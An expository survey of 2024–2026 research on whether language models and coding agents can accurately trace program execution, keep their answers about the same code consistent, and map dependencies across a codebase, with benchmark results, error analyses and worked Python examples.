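No published study appears to have tried the operator swap on the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly solved it for short programs in 2025, so newer models can probably handle those. It is less certain whether they can follow new rules through hundreds of lines of code.

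The closest recent evidence comes from esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and which few people use. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems, along with documentation for the language they had to use. The best models solved all 80 in Python. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and interpreter feedback after each. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. Esoteric languages are hard to write even for someone who knows the rules, so the scores don't measure rule-following alone.

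Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could save files and run code without limit. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

The two strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, often avoided writing directly in the difficult languages. For Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. A weaker agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own. It solved the same number after reading a description of the strategy, but 64 with a small library of Python helper code.

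A generator of this kind contains the rules of the unfamiliar language as ordinary code, so the agent doesn't have to apply them from memory on every line. *Code over Words* (2026) uses the same idea for grid tasks whose rules can change. A model writes the current rules as a Python function, which a conventional search program uses to plan, and the model rewrites the function whenever the rules change. An agent faced with swapped operators could write a short script that swaps them back, then run the program as ordinary C. It would have to read the new rules correctly only once, when writing the script.

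## Do a model's answers about the same program agree with each other?

A model can give a wrong answer because it made a coherent mistake, such as giving swapped operators their usual C meanings, or because it has no coherent picture of the program. A single answer can't show which, so researchers ask a model several questions about one program and check whether the answers are consistent.

### Four questions about one run

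*Evaluating Large Language Models with Runtime Behavior of Program Execution* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced REval, an early test of this kind built from two collections of hand-written Python code. Given a program, an input and a statement, a model answers four questions: whether the statement runs, what value and type a certain variable has after it, which line runs next, and what the program outputs.

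The researchers treat the questions as a ladder on which each answer needs the knowledge behind the one before. A model that gets one question wrong shouldn't get a later one right. Their incremental consistency score gives each problem a number of points and averages them:

| Statement runs? | Variable | Next line | Output | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | 100 |
| right | right | right | wrong | 50 |
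| right | right | wrong | wrong | 25 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 12.5 |
| any other pattern | | | | 0 |

The 15 models averaged 10.3 points. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, with 42.5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo came second with 20.6.

These scores mostly reflect ordinary errors rather than incoherence. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the four questions was 88.4%, 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6%. If its answers to the four had been unrelated, it would still have scored about 35. Its answers therefore fitted together somewhat better than chance, and inaccuracy explains much of the gap between its score and 100.

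The score also isn't a measure of internal consistency in the sense used here. Four wrong answers that all fit one mistaken state get zero points. And the ladder isn't strictly logical, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. This code finds the largest prime factor of `n`:

```python
largest = 1
for j in range(2, n + 1):
    if n % j == 0 and is_prime(j):
        largest = max(largest, j)
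return largest
```

The question was which line runs after `largest = max(largest, j)` when `n` is 15. GPT-4-Turbo correctly chose the `for` line, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama 34B chose `return`. But Python goes back to the `for` line after every pass, including the last, so a model can answer correctly without knowing the value of `largest`. If it then got that value wrong, it would score zero, even though its two answers don't conflict.

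### Ten inputs for each program

Spiess and colleagues asked models only for outputs, but on ten altered inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval programs. The table shows results for four of their 14 models. The last column is the share of programs on which a model would get all ten outputs right if its errors were independent, calculated by raising its accuracy on altered inputs to the tenth power.

| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | All ten right | All ten right if errors were independent |
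|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 1% |

If GPT-5.2's errors were independent, it would get all ten answers right on about 10% of programs ($0.796^{10} \approx 0.10$). It got all ten right on 56%, so its errors cluster by program. This suggests that it understands some programs and not others.

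GPT-5.2 must have understood many programs well enough to get some inputs right but not others. On the 300 programs where it made at least one mistake, it still got about 54% of the inputs right. If it had fully understood some programs and not understood the rest at all, it would have got all ten inputs right on about 80% of programs and all ten wrong on the others. The actual share of programs with all ten right was between 10% and 80%. One possible reason for the mixed results is that some inputs send a program through more loops and branches. Across all 14 models, accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one branching decision to 34% on runs with more than 27, though Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

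Clustering isn't strong evidence that a model understands programs, either. Nemotron 14B, a far weaker model, shows it even more strongly. Clustering can arise because some programs are easier than others, and almost any model will get all ten answers right on a function that returns its input unchanged. Altered inputs can also take the same path through the code, so ten correct answers may require only one insight.

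Spiess and colleagues separately changed the code and kept the original inputs. In one version they rearranged the code without changing its behavior, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or inserting code that has no effect. In another they renamed the variables with common names from unrelated projects. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to 76.4% on the rearranged code and 75.8% on the renamed code. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.2% to 95.8% and 98.4%, respectively. Most of the smaller open models lost only a few points, so GPT-5.2 looks like the least robust model in the study.

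### Did GPT-5.2 recall the benchmark?

A result from later in the same study changes how to read these numbers. The researchers had written a new prompt that told models to analyze types carefully and to report exceptions (the errors that stop a Python program). When they used it on the ordinary CRUXEval items, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs fell to 76.2%. Here are all of its results together:

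| What differed from the published benchmark | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99% |
| input | 79.6% |
| arrangement of the code | 76.4% |
| variable names | 75.8% |
| prompt | 76.2% |
| prompt and input | 76.0% |

Any single change lowers the score by about 20 points, and changing both the input and the prompt lowers it barely any further. We would expect this pattern if GPT-5.2 had memorized many of the published items and recalled the answers only when the whole text looked familiar. A poor grasp of programs can't easily explain the drop from a new prompt, which leaves the program and input unchanged. The items could have been in the training data, since CRUXEval came out in 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* model page gives a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025.

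A rival explanation is that the new prompt made GPT-5.2 predict exceptions that never happened. Spiess and colleagues found that it did this in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. That is enough to explain the small drop on altered inputs, from 79.6% to 76.0%, but not the 23-point drop on the originals. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model that overfits less. They leave most of GPT-5.2's drop unexplained and don't themselves propose benchmark recall as a cause.

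Recall is therefore the most likely explanation, but it hasn't been proven. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) uses a more direct test, which changes a program so that its original output is no longer correct and counts how often a model still gives that output. Counting how many of GPT-5.2's wrong answers on altered inputs match the original outputs would do much to settle the question.

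If recall supplied the top 20 points, GPT-5.2 could work out roughly 76% to 80% of the answers for itself. But it was at a serious disadvantage, because it had to state each output immediately, without any working. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings because developers often do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the default reasoning effort for this model is "none", so it produces no hidden reasoning before it answers. The guide recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps when it runs this way, but the CRUXEval prompt included the instruction "Do NOT output any extra information". GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro presumably did reason under their defaults, which would explain how Nano, a small, cheap model, beat OpenAI's flagship.

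Reasoning greatly improves accuracy on this kind of task. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of all questions correctly with high reasoning effort and 25.2% with reasoning off. Even on inputs that led to shorter runs, turning reasoning off halved its score to 46.2%.

Gemini 3 Pro got all ten altered inputs right on 97% of programs, which is hard to do without something close to a consistent picture of short functions. Its results are better evidence of what a leading model could do at the end of 2025 than those for GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 wasn't allowed to think. For the same reason, the GPT-5.2 results don't support Spiess and colleagues' broad conclusion that even frontier models lack robustness.

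The October 2026 benchmark uses much larger programs, and a model's answers about one program are less uniform there. Models with high reasoning effort made 1,372 pairs of predictions, each pair about the output of the same Python source on two inputs, one of which led to a longer run. In about a quarter of the pairs, the model got only one of the two right, the shorter run in 339 pairs and the longer run in 26.

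### Contradictions that come from the prompt

Spiess and colleagues also kept the altered inputs that made a program crash. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception for only 14.8% of them. Adding an instruction to report exceptions and one worked example raised the figure to 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 48.6% to 98.2%.

GPT-5.2's answers under the two prompts contradict each other in hundreds of cases, with a normal value predicted in one answer and a crash in the other. But the original prompt asks for a literal value to complete an assertion, which leaves no obvious place for an exception, so GPT-5.2 gave a value even though it could evidently recognize most of the crashes. A low score or a disagreement between two answers may show only that the researchers asked a poor question.

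The same problem affects a prominent result in *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). *CoRE* tested eight models on several working solutions to each coding problem, and also asked about intermediate values during a run. GPT-5 predicted every output correctly for 84.6% of problems but correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values. The researchers call this "superficial execution", meaning that a model reaches the right output without correctly following the run.

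GPT-5 answered 64.9% of the intermediate questions when prompted to work step by step, up from 19.0% with the plain prompt. The same change took OpenAI's o3 from 9.7% to 67.6%. Claude 3.7, an older model that was much worse at predicting outputs, answered 61.9% with the plain prompt. Claude 3.7 is unlikely to follow programs three times as well as GPT-5, so GPT-5's low score probably reflects how it responded to the plain prompt more than its grasp of execution.

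The remaining gap between 64.9% and GPT-5's much higher accuracy on outputs could be real, but the scores look suspicious. With step-by-step prompting, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68%, although their results on outputs were far apart. A shared ceiling like that can arise when some questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. Language models wrote the questions, and human experts checked them.

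### Different code, same behavior

The other half of CoRE tests whether a model's predictions stay correct when the code changes but the task doesn't. The benchmark has 255 solutions to 60 problems, all written by language models. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 averaged 95.4% accuracy and got every prediction right on 84.6% of problems. Claude 4.5 averaged 89.8% but got every prediction right on only 65.9%. The second measure is harsh because a typical problem has about four solutions and eight test inputs, so a model fails the problem if it gets one of more than 30 predictions wrong.

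Models tended to do best on code written by models from their own family. OpenAI's models scored 98.2% on solutions that OpenAI's models had written. *ReMind* (2025) found the same bias in all five models it tested. If a model worked purely from the rules of Python, it shouldn't matter who wrote the code. The bias therefore shows that style affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that models rely only on style, since human programmers also read familiar styles more easily.

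Researchers can also show a model two programs and ask whether they behave identically. *EquiBench* (2025) tested 17 models this way on 2,400 pairs of programs, using only yes-or-no answers. A yes or no doesn't show whether the model has a coherent account of how the programs correspond. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026), Wang, Miltner and Chen asked five current models for both the answer and that account.

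The test uses 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two small languages. Both languages use unfamiliar symbols, and one also inverts the conditions of `if` and `while`. To prove a pair equivalent, a model splits the two programs into matching fragments and states how their variables are related before and after each pair of fragments runs. Software then checks each claim and whether the claims together prove the programs equivalent. Few other tests come so close to measuring whether a model's statements about a program are consistent with each other.

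| Model | Correct verdict | Accepted proof, first attempt | Malformed proof, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 38% |

The verdicts are weak evidence because every pair was equivalent, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. The proofs separate the models much better, but many of the failures were formatting errors. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's feedback, Opus 5.5 reached 97.5%.

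GPT-6-Luna's verdicts on whether two programs are equivalent were inconsistent across two languages, one with ordinary conditions and one with inverted conditions. Each of the 100 pairs of programs in one language has a counterpart with the same behavior in the other. Luna recognized 91 pairs as equivalent in the ordinary language and 66 in the inverted one, so it must have given different verdicts on at least 25 of the 100 matching pairs.

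Opus 5.5 contradicted itself within a single answer. The programs were two versions of a loop that draws one row of an image, pixel by pixel. Both need `x` and `y` to be zero when they start a pixel. The original version resets them at the end of each pixel, and the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. Opus correctly explained this difference in timing, but it also claimed that `x` and `y` are equal in the two versions each time the outer loop returns to its start, which can't be true given that difference. Wang and colleagues give an input for which `x` is 5 at the end of the first pixel. When the loop returns to its start, the original version has already set `x` to 0, but `x` is still 5 in the optimized version.

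The final verdict was still right, because the optimized version resets `x` before using it. Set B in the aliasing example showed the same kind of failure, with a correct final value but answers that couldn't all be true. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it first assumed most of what it needed to prove. But when asked to justify that assumption, it repaired the failure by working out a correct relation, with separate cases for the moments before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last.

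The researchers also took individual claims from the models' proofs and asked the same model, in a separate session, whether each was true. Of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, the models correctly rejected 384, contradicting their own proofs, and accepted the other 27. An agent can therefore catch many of its mistakes, though not all, by rechecking its claims one at a time.

### Forward and backward prediction

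A model that understands a function should be able to predict its output from an input, and an input from its output. On real-world code, the models in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) predicted outputs correctly 54.2% of the time and inputs 46.9% of the time. On the more complex problems, the figures were 36.1% and 28.2%. These averages show that predicting inputs was harder for these models, but not whether a model's answers in the two directions agree.

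*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) uses compression algorithms to test whether a model's answers agree, because each compressed text corresponds to exactly one original. Run-length encoding, the simplest of the four algorithms, turns `aaab` into three `a`s and one `b`. Each text gives four tasks, since the model sees the code for either compressing or decompressing and has to either apply it or work out its reverse.

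The paper reports that models often pass the separate tasks but fail the combined round trip, even with run-length encoding. It interprets this as a sign of "mutually inconsistent internal representations". Training on execution traces helped only modestly. Asking the models to review their own answers also helped modestly, but stopped helping after one round.

The conclusion may be too strong. A model that gets each of four tasks right 80% of the time will, if its errors are independent, get all four right only 41% of the time. Occasional mistakes can therefore produce a large gap between the separate and combined scores, even if the model has no deeper inconsistency. The 15 models were also small (1 to 33 billion parameters), and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

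Hasanov and colleagues tested models on paired tasks, in which a model must say which lines of a program run and how to reach a branch that was skipped. Larger models and models trained to reason weren't reliably better at the pair. The same difficulty applies here, since a model can fail at one half of a pair simply because that half is hard.

A model can also predict a valid input without following the whole function. Suppose a long function ends with `return len(s) > 3`, and the required output is `True`. A very long string will probably work, whatever the rest of the function does to `s`. *CodeCrash* (2025) found evidence of this when it added misleading comments and messages to programs. These additions didn't reduce accuracy at predicting inputs, because they pointed models toward shortcuts that happened to give valid answers.

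A cleaner test would use the model's own answers. Researchers could ask a model for an input that makes a function return `"xxxxaa"`, then ask in a new session what the function returns for that input. If the second answer isn't `"xxxxaa"`, the model has contradicted itself, whether or not either answer is correct. This test wouldn't penalize a model for finding one of the two questions harder. CRUXEval already contains the functions and outputs needed to run it.

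## Where step-by-step simulation of a program goes wrong

A model that has learned every rule of Python can still get a long program wrong, because one wrong step can make later steps wrong too. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, it gets all $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. The chance of getting 128 steps right is about 28% at 99% accuracy per step and about 88% at 99.9%. These two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of very short functions.

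Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a run can be before the chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If the chance $s$ of getting every step right is set at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can simulate about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can simulate about 693.

Errors in real traces aren't independent, which sometimes makes the final output more likely to be right. If the 3.1% of wrong states in CWM's CRUXEval traces were scattered at random, a trace of only ten states would be entirely right 73% of the time, but CWM got 87.7% of the final outputs right. Its wrong states presumably cluster, because a wrong value stays wrong until the program overwrites it.

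### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant during a long run. They gave models a dictionary that maps common words to integers from -99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This is equivalent to running the line `total += d[word]` repeatedly.

Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

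To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as more errors were added. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

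Turning on reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped a model that didn't reason, but this works only if those turns contain everything the next step needs, such as a running total. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

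The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models that answered directly could add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though newer models have since replaced all three. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in every 9,750 steps and Gemini one in every 540.

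A running total is much easier to follow than most programs. It has one variable and no branches, and the prompt lists every step in order. The numbers can also be added in any order, which affects what a Transformer can compute without writing out intermediate steps.

### What a Transformer can't do in one pass

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer program gives it more text to process in parallel but no more layers to work through sequential steps. The complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ describes this kind of computation. It contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows at most polynomially with the input, and whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. *M²RNN* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that Transformers can solve only problems in this class when they answer without writing out steps.

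Adding a list of numbers is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Shuffling five values probably isn't:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = b, d, a, e, c
a, b, c, d, e = e, a, d, c, b
```

Python reads everything to the right of the equals sign before it assigns anything, so each line rearranges the five values. The task is to say where the values end up after many such lines. With two values, it would be enough to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Five is the smallest number of values for which nobody knows a shortcut of this kind.

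Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-value problem is complete for a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$, as *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains. Circuits for problems in this class can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be converted into this one, which is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations to study state tracking in general. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) encodes the shuffles as chess moves, which shows that following a chess game from its list of moves is at least as hard as the five-value problem.

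The limit therefore depends on the assumption that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is strictly smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which theorists widely believe but haven't proved. In November 2026, an AI-written proof settled a related question about polynomials. However, Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, the kind at issue here.

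Even if the assumption is true, the theory rules out only a fixed network that works at every length. A particular model might still handle 128 shuffles. It could combine them in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish after seven rounds, which a Transformer with dozens of layers may have room for. In practice, models fail long before they reach the theoretical limit. Those that answered directly couldn't add more than six numbers, although addition is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and in a follow-up test they couldn't multiply even two 2×2 matrices.

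A model can get past this limit by writing out the intermediate states. If the five variables start as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can write 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 after the first line. For the second line, it only has to rearrange those five numbers, which gives 3, 2, 5, 1, 4. A program of 128 lines gets 128 small steps, so the amount of sequential work grows with the program even though the network's depth stays fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a Transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve.

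This result shows what some Transformer could do, but not what training produces. A model that writes out its steps still has to get each one right.

### Strings in the Code World Model

Meta's CWM writes out program states in this way. In February 2026, Rahmani examined where it still goes wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per trace, CWM got 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs right and 14.2% wrong, and ran out of tokens on the remaining 0.8%.

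CWM was wrong on about 22% of the programs that return a string and 7% of the others. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. A second benchmark, HumanEval, showed the same pattern, though with only 32 wrong answers.

To test whether programs that return strings simply do harder things, Rahmani built chains of small functions, each taking the previous one's result as input. The string chains used 15 functions that CWM got right at least 90% of the time when it simulated them individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%.

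| Functions in the chain | CWM's accuracy on strings | Expected from independent errors at 95.3% per function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Ordinary accumulation of errors explains less than a third of the fall at depth five. Some of the remaining gap could come from how the functions were chosen, since each had only ten trial runs and a few may have passed the 90% mark by luck. But chaining also seems to make the strings harder to handle. In one prompt, the first function turns `qgjucy` into `q-g-j-u-c-y`, and the next puts every second character in upper case. Those characters are all hyphens, so nothing changes, but a model has to keep track of individual characters to predict this.

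CWM scored 100% on chains of five functions for seven other data types (booleans, bitwise operations, arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries), with ten samples for each type. Rahmani concludes that the problem is how models represent strings, not the chaining of functions. That may be right, but some of the functions for other types are also simpler. They return their input unchanged or add a zero to a list, while several of the string functions loop over every character. A fairer test would run the same operations on a string and on a list of its characters.

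### How tokenization can hide a character

Rahmani attributes the trouble with strings to tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens. In one example, the program splits `a-.-.b` at each `-.` separator. The correct result is `['a', '', 'b']`, with an empty string in the middle because the two separators are adjacent. CWM answered `['a', '-', 'b']`.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `-.` | `-.` |
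| `a-.-.b` | `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.`, `b` |

On its own, the separator is a single token, but that token never appears in the longer string because the tokenizer groups the characters differently. The first separator consists of the token `-` and the first half of the token `.-`, and the second consists of the other half and the token `.`. To split the string correctly, the model must have learned how `.-` is spelled. The stray hyphen in CWM's answer may be the half of `.-` that it failed to assign to a separator.

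A second example fits the explanation less well. The program searches for `" B "` in the text `" BaB "`. There is no match, but CWM found one. Here too, the tokens for the pattern don't all appear in the text. But a model that simply compared tokens would correctly find no match, so something else must have gone wrong.

Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs so that more intermediate values appeared in the trace, and replaced some string searches with loops over single characters. This raised CRUXEval accuracy from 85.0% to 90.4%, but accuracy on five-function string chains rose only from 25% to 28%. The character loops covered only operations such as finding or replacing one character, which few of the chained functions use. Tokenization is therefore a plausible cause of many string errors, but these experiments don't show how many it causes.

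### Two errors that look like gaps in semantics

Rahmani's catalog of failures also contains errors that have little to do with strings. In one program, a loop removes items from the list it is going through:

```python
for letter in ls:
    if not letter.istitle():
        ls.remove(letter)
```

Python tracks its place in the list with a position number. When the loop removes an item, the later items move one place toward the start of the list, so the loop skips the next item. The position isn't a local variable, so CWM's traces never record it. CWM has to infer it from the rest of the trace, and it got this program wrong.

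Another program inserts items into a list while looping over part of the same list:

```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

This program ends, and the catalog gives its correct result as `[-2, 4, -4]`, but Rahmani describes the case as an infinite loop and counts it as a trace that grew too long. The expression `numbers[index:]` builds a new list, so the insertions don't lengthen the loop. CWM probably treated the new list and the growing one as the same object. If so, the underlying error was about aliasing, and the token limit only cut off the trace that resulted.

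### Losing the place in the program

Rahmani then tested CWM on programs that shuffle five variables 8 to 128 times. Its accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. This looks like the failure to track state that the theory predicts, but the traces show a different cause. Here is a shorter example with three variables:

| Line in the program | Line CWM wrote | State CWM wrote | Correct state |
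|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c = 6, 6, 8` | the same | 6, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 8 |
| `a, b, c = b, c, a` | the same | 6, 8, 6 | 6, 8, 6 |
| `a, b, c = b, a, c` | `a, b, c = c, a, b` | 6, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 6 |

In the last row, CWM wrote a line that isn't in the program and then executed it correctly. Most of its failures began this way. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at every step, CWM had to predict only the states, and it was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. If the errors were independent, that would be about one wrong state in every 1,200.

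GPT-5 also got worse as the programs got longer. It was instructed to trace the steps but output only the final values, so its mistakes are harder to locate.

Rahmani concludes that the main problem is choosing the wrong action and not updating the state. In most world models, the action comes from outside, for example from a person steering a robot. In a program, the code and the current values determine which statement comes next. Simulating a single function therefore takes two abilities:

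$$\sigma_t = T(\sigma_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = C(s_t, \sigma_t).$$

Here $T$ gives the new values and $C$ gives the next statement. In this test, CWM was good at $T$ and bad at $C$. A program's state includes the point it has reached, so CWM did lose track of the state, but only of the part that its traces don't record as a number.

In these programs, $C$ is trivial because the next statement is always the next line down, so CWM's failures are copying errors rather than misunderstandings of how Python chooses a branch. These errors may occur because the lines look so alike. Five variables allow only 120 different shuffles, so a program of 128 random ones would contain about 79 distinct lines. A model that finds its place by looking for the line it has just written could easily continue from the wrong copy. Adding line numbers to the traces would be a simple way to test this.

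In code with branches, a wrong value can also send the simulation to the wrong line. Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by running each step on its own in an interpreter, starting from the state and line that the model wrote, and checking whether the model's next state follows. The neural debuggers of Beck and colleagues simulated more varied Python code and were worse at predicting values than the next line, so CWM's trouble with long lists of shuffles may be unusual.

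### How reasoning models go wrong

Most models simulate code in ordinary language instead of a fixed trace format. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) studied how four of them fail: DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. The study used 427 Python programs, each with five typical inputs, five edge cases such as very long or empty inputs, and two invalid inputs. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the type of input and the source of the programs.

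On valid inputs, the models were wrong about 8% of the time. Edge cases produced nearly twice as many errors as typical inputs. The researchers read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and sorted the errors into nine categories. The shares below come from adding up their counts for all four models:

| Category | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | counted 96 items in a list of 100 |
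| Indexing | 9% | took `range(-11, 0, -1)` to count up from -11, when it produces nothing |
| Misreported output | 8% | worked out `aaayyyaba` but answered `aaayyyaab` |
| Skipped statements | 8% | left out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or logic | 7% | treated 2,639 as a prime number |
| Misread input | 7% | got the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 6% | judged two different characters to be equal in an `if` |
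| Built-in functions | 4% | gave the wrong value for an MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 2% | claimed that a slow program would time out |

Control flow errors rank seventh by Abdollahi and colleagues' counts, although their paper describes them as the second most common category. Skipped statements and control flow errors together make up about 14% of the errors, so these models miscomputed values far more often than they lost track of which statement to run. The first mistake was usually in a simple statement such as an assignment or a sum.

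The categories depend on human judgment, and they describe the reasoning a model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. They also overlap. For example, if a model judges two different characters to be equal in an `if`, that counts as a control flow error, but the model may have understood the `if` and misread a character.

The researchers then tried to repair the computation errors. For each one, they wrote a short Python expression for the calculation the model got wrong, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its reasoning. This fixed 58% of the errors. An agent that had to find its own mistakes would probably do worse, because here people had already found them. In the remaining cases, some models didn't use the correct value, while others made a new mistake later or had also misunderstood a loop or branch. So a failure labeled "computation error"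 may involve problems besides the arithmetic.

### Which errors suggest a missing model of computation?

An error is good evidence of a gap in a model's understanding of program semantics if it persists when the run is short, the values are simple and the model can write out every step. Most of the errors above don't meet these conditions. A model that miscounts a list of 100 items may count five correctly, and CWM executed shuffles almost perfectly once it had the right lines. These failures come mainly from length. Splitting `a-.-.b` is a short task, but the error may come from tokenization, since it could disappear if the same characters were separate tokens.

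The mistake about `range(-11, 0, -1)` is different because the numbers are small and a single rule settles the question. The range counts down, and -11 is already below 0, so Python doesn't run the loop. Removing items from a list during a loop and evaluating `-inf + inf` each depend on a single rule too. Gemini evaluated the latter as 0, but the result is NaN ("not a number"). In each case, the model seems to have applied a rule that works for more common code. These are single examples, however, and nobody has reported whether the models repeat the mistakes on new programs.

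Semantic errors are probably a minority. Even if every error in indexing, control flow and built-in functions were semantic, these would make up about a fifth of the reasoning models' wrong answers, or less than 2% of their predictions on valid inputs. Some computation errors are semantic too, but many indexing and control flow errors are slips.

These errors may matter more for a coding agent than their number suggests. An agent rarely needs to add up 2,000 numbers itself, because it can run the program. But an agent that treats removing items from a list while looping over it as safe may write that loop into someone's software. The code will pass its tests as long as no test puts two unwanted items next to each other.

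## Do agents hold a stable picture of a whole codebase?

An agent can know exactly what every function in a program does and still break the program, because it also has to know how the files depend on one another. Import statements show many of these links, but not all. A function can call code in another module, one module's output can become another's input, and a configuration file can decide which modules a program loads. Suppose `pipeline_config.json` contains `{"stages": ["mod_a", "mod_c"]}`, and the program reads it like this:

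```python
# registry.py
import importlib, json

def load_stages():
    with open("pipeline_config.json") as f:
        names = json.load(f)["stages"]
    return [importlib.import_module("stages." + n) for n in names]
```

The program loads `stages/mod_a.py` when it runs, but no import statement mentions that file. An agent that followed the imports in `registry.py` would find only Python's own `importlib` and `json`. It might conclude that nothing uses `mod_a.py` and delete the file, and the program would then crash at `load_stages`. To see that the program uses the file, the agent has to read both the configuration file and the code that interprets it.

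*DeepDiscovery* (2026) gives an example involving five files, including a routing configuration and a topic registry. A search that followed a graph of the code found two of the five. A coding agent's own search found three but missed the registry.

Codebases also have rules that forbid one part from depending on another. A team might forbid the code that draws web pages from importing the code that accesses the database, so that every request goes through a layer of checks. In code that follows this rule, the only sign of it is the absence of such imports, so an agent has to learn the rule from a test, a document or the general structure of the project.

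### Theory of Code Space

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested whether models can build a map of these links and rules. Its March 2026 experiments used three automatically generated Python codebases, each with 27 to 30 modules and 70 to 84 links. Each codebase passes data through a series of stages, which a registry loads from a configuration file, as in the example above. File names such as `mod_a.py` don't show what the modules do, and some modules are decoys that are not part of the main process.

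The agent can list a directory, open a file, search for text, or look up the signature and description of one function or class. A search returns only locations, so the agent has to open a file to see the code. It can take only 20 actions, too few to open every file. After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent to give its current map in a structured format, which doesn't count toward the limit.

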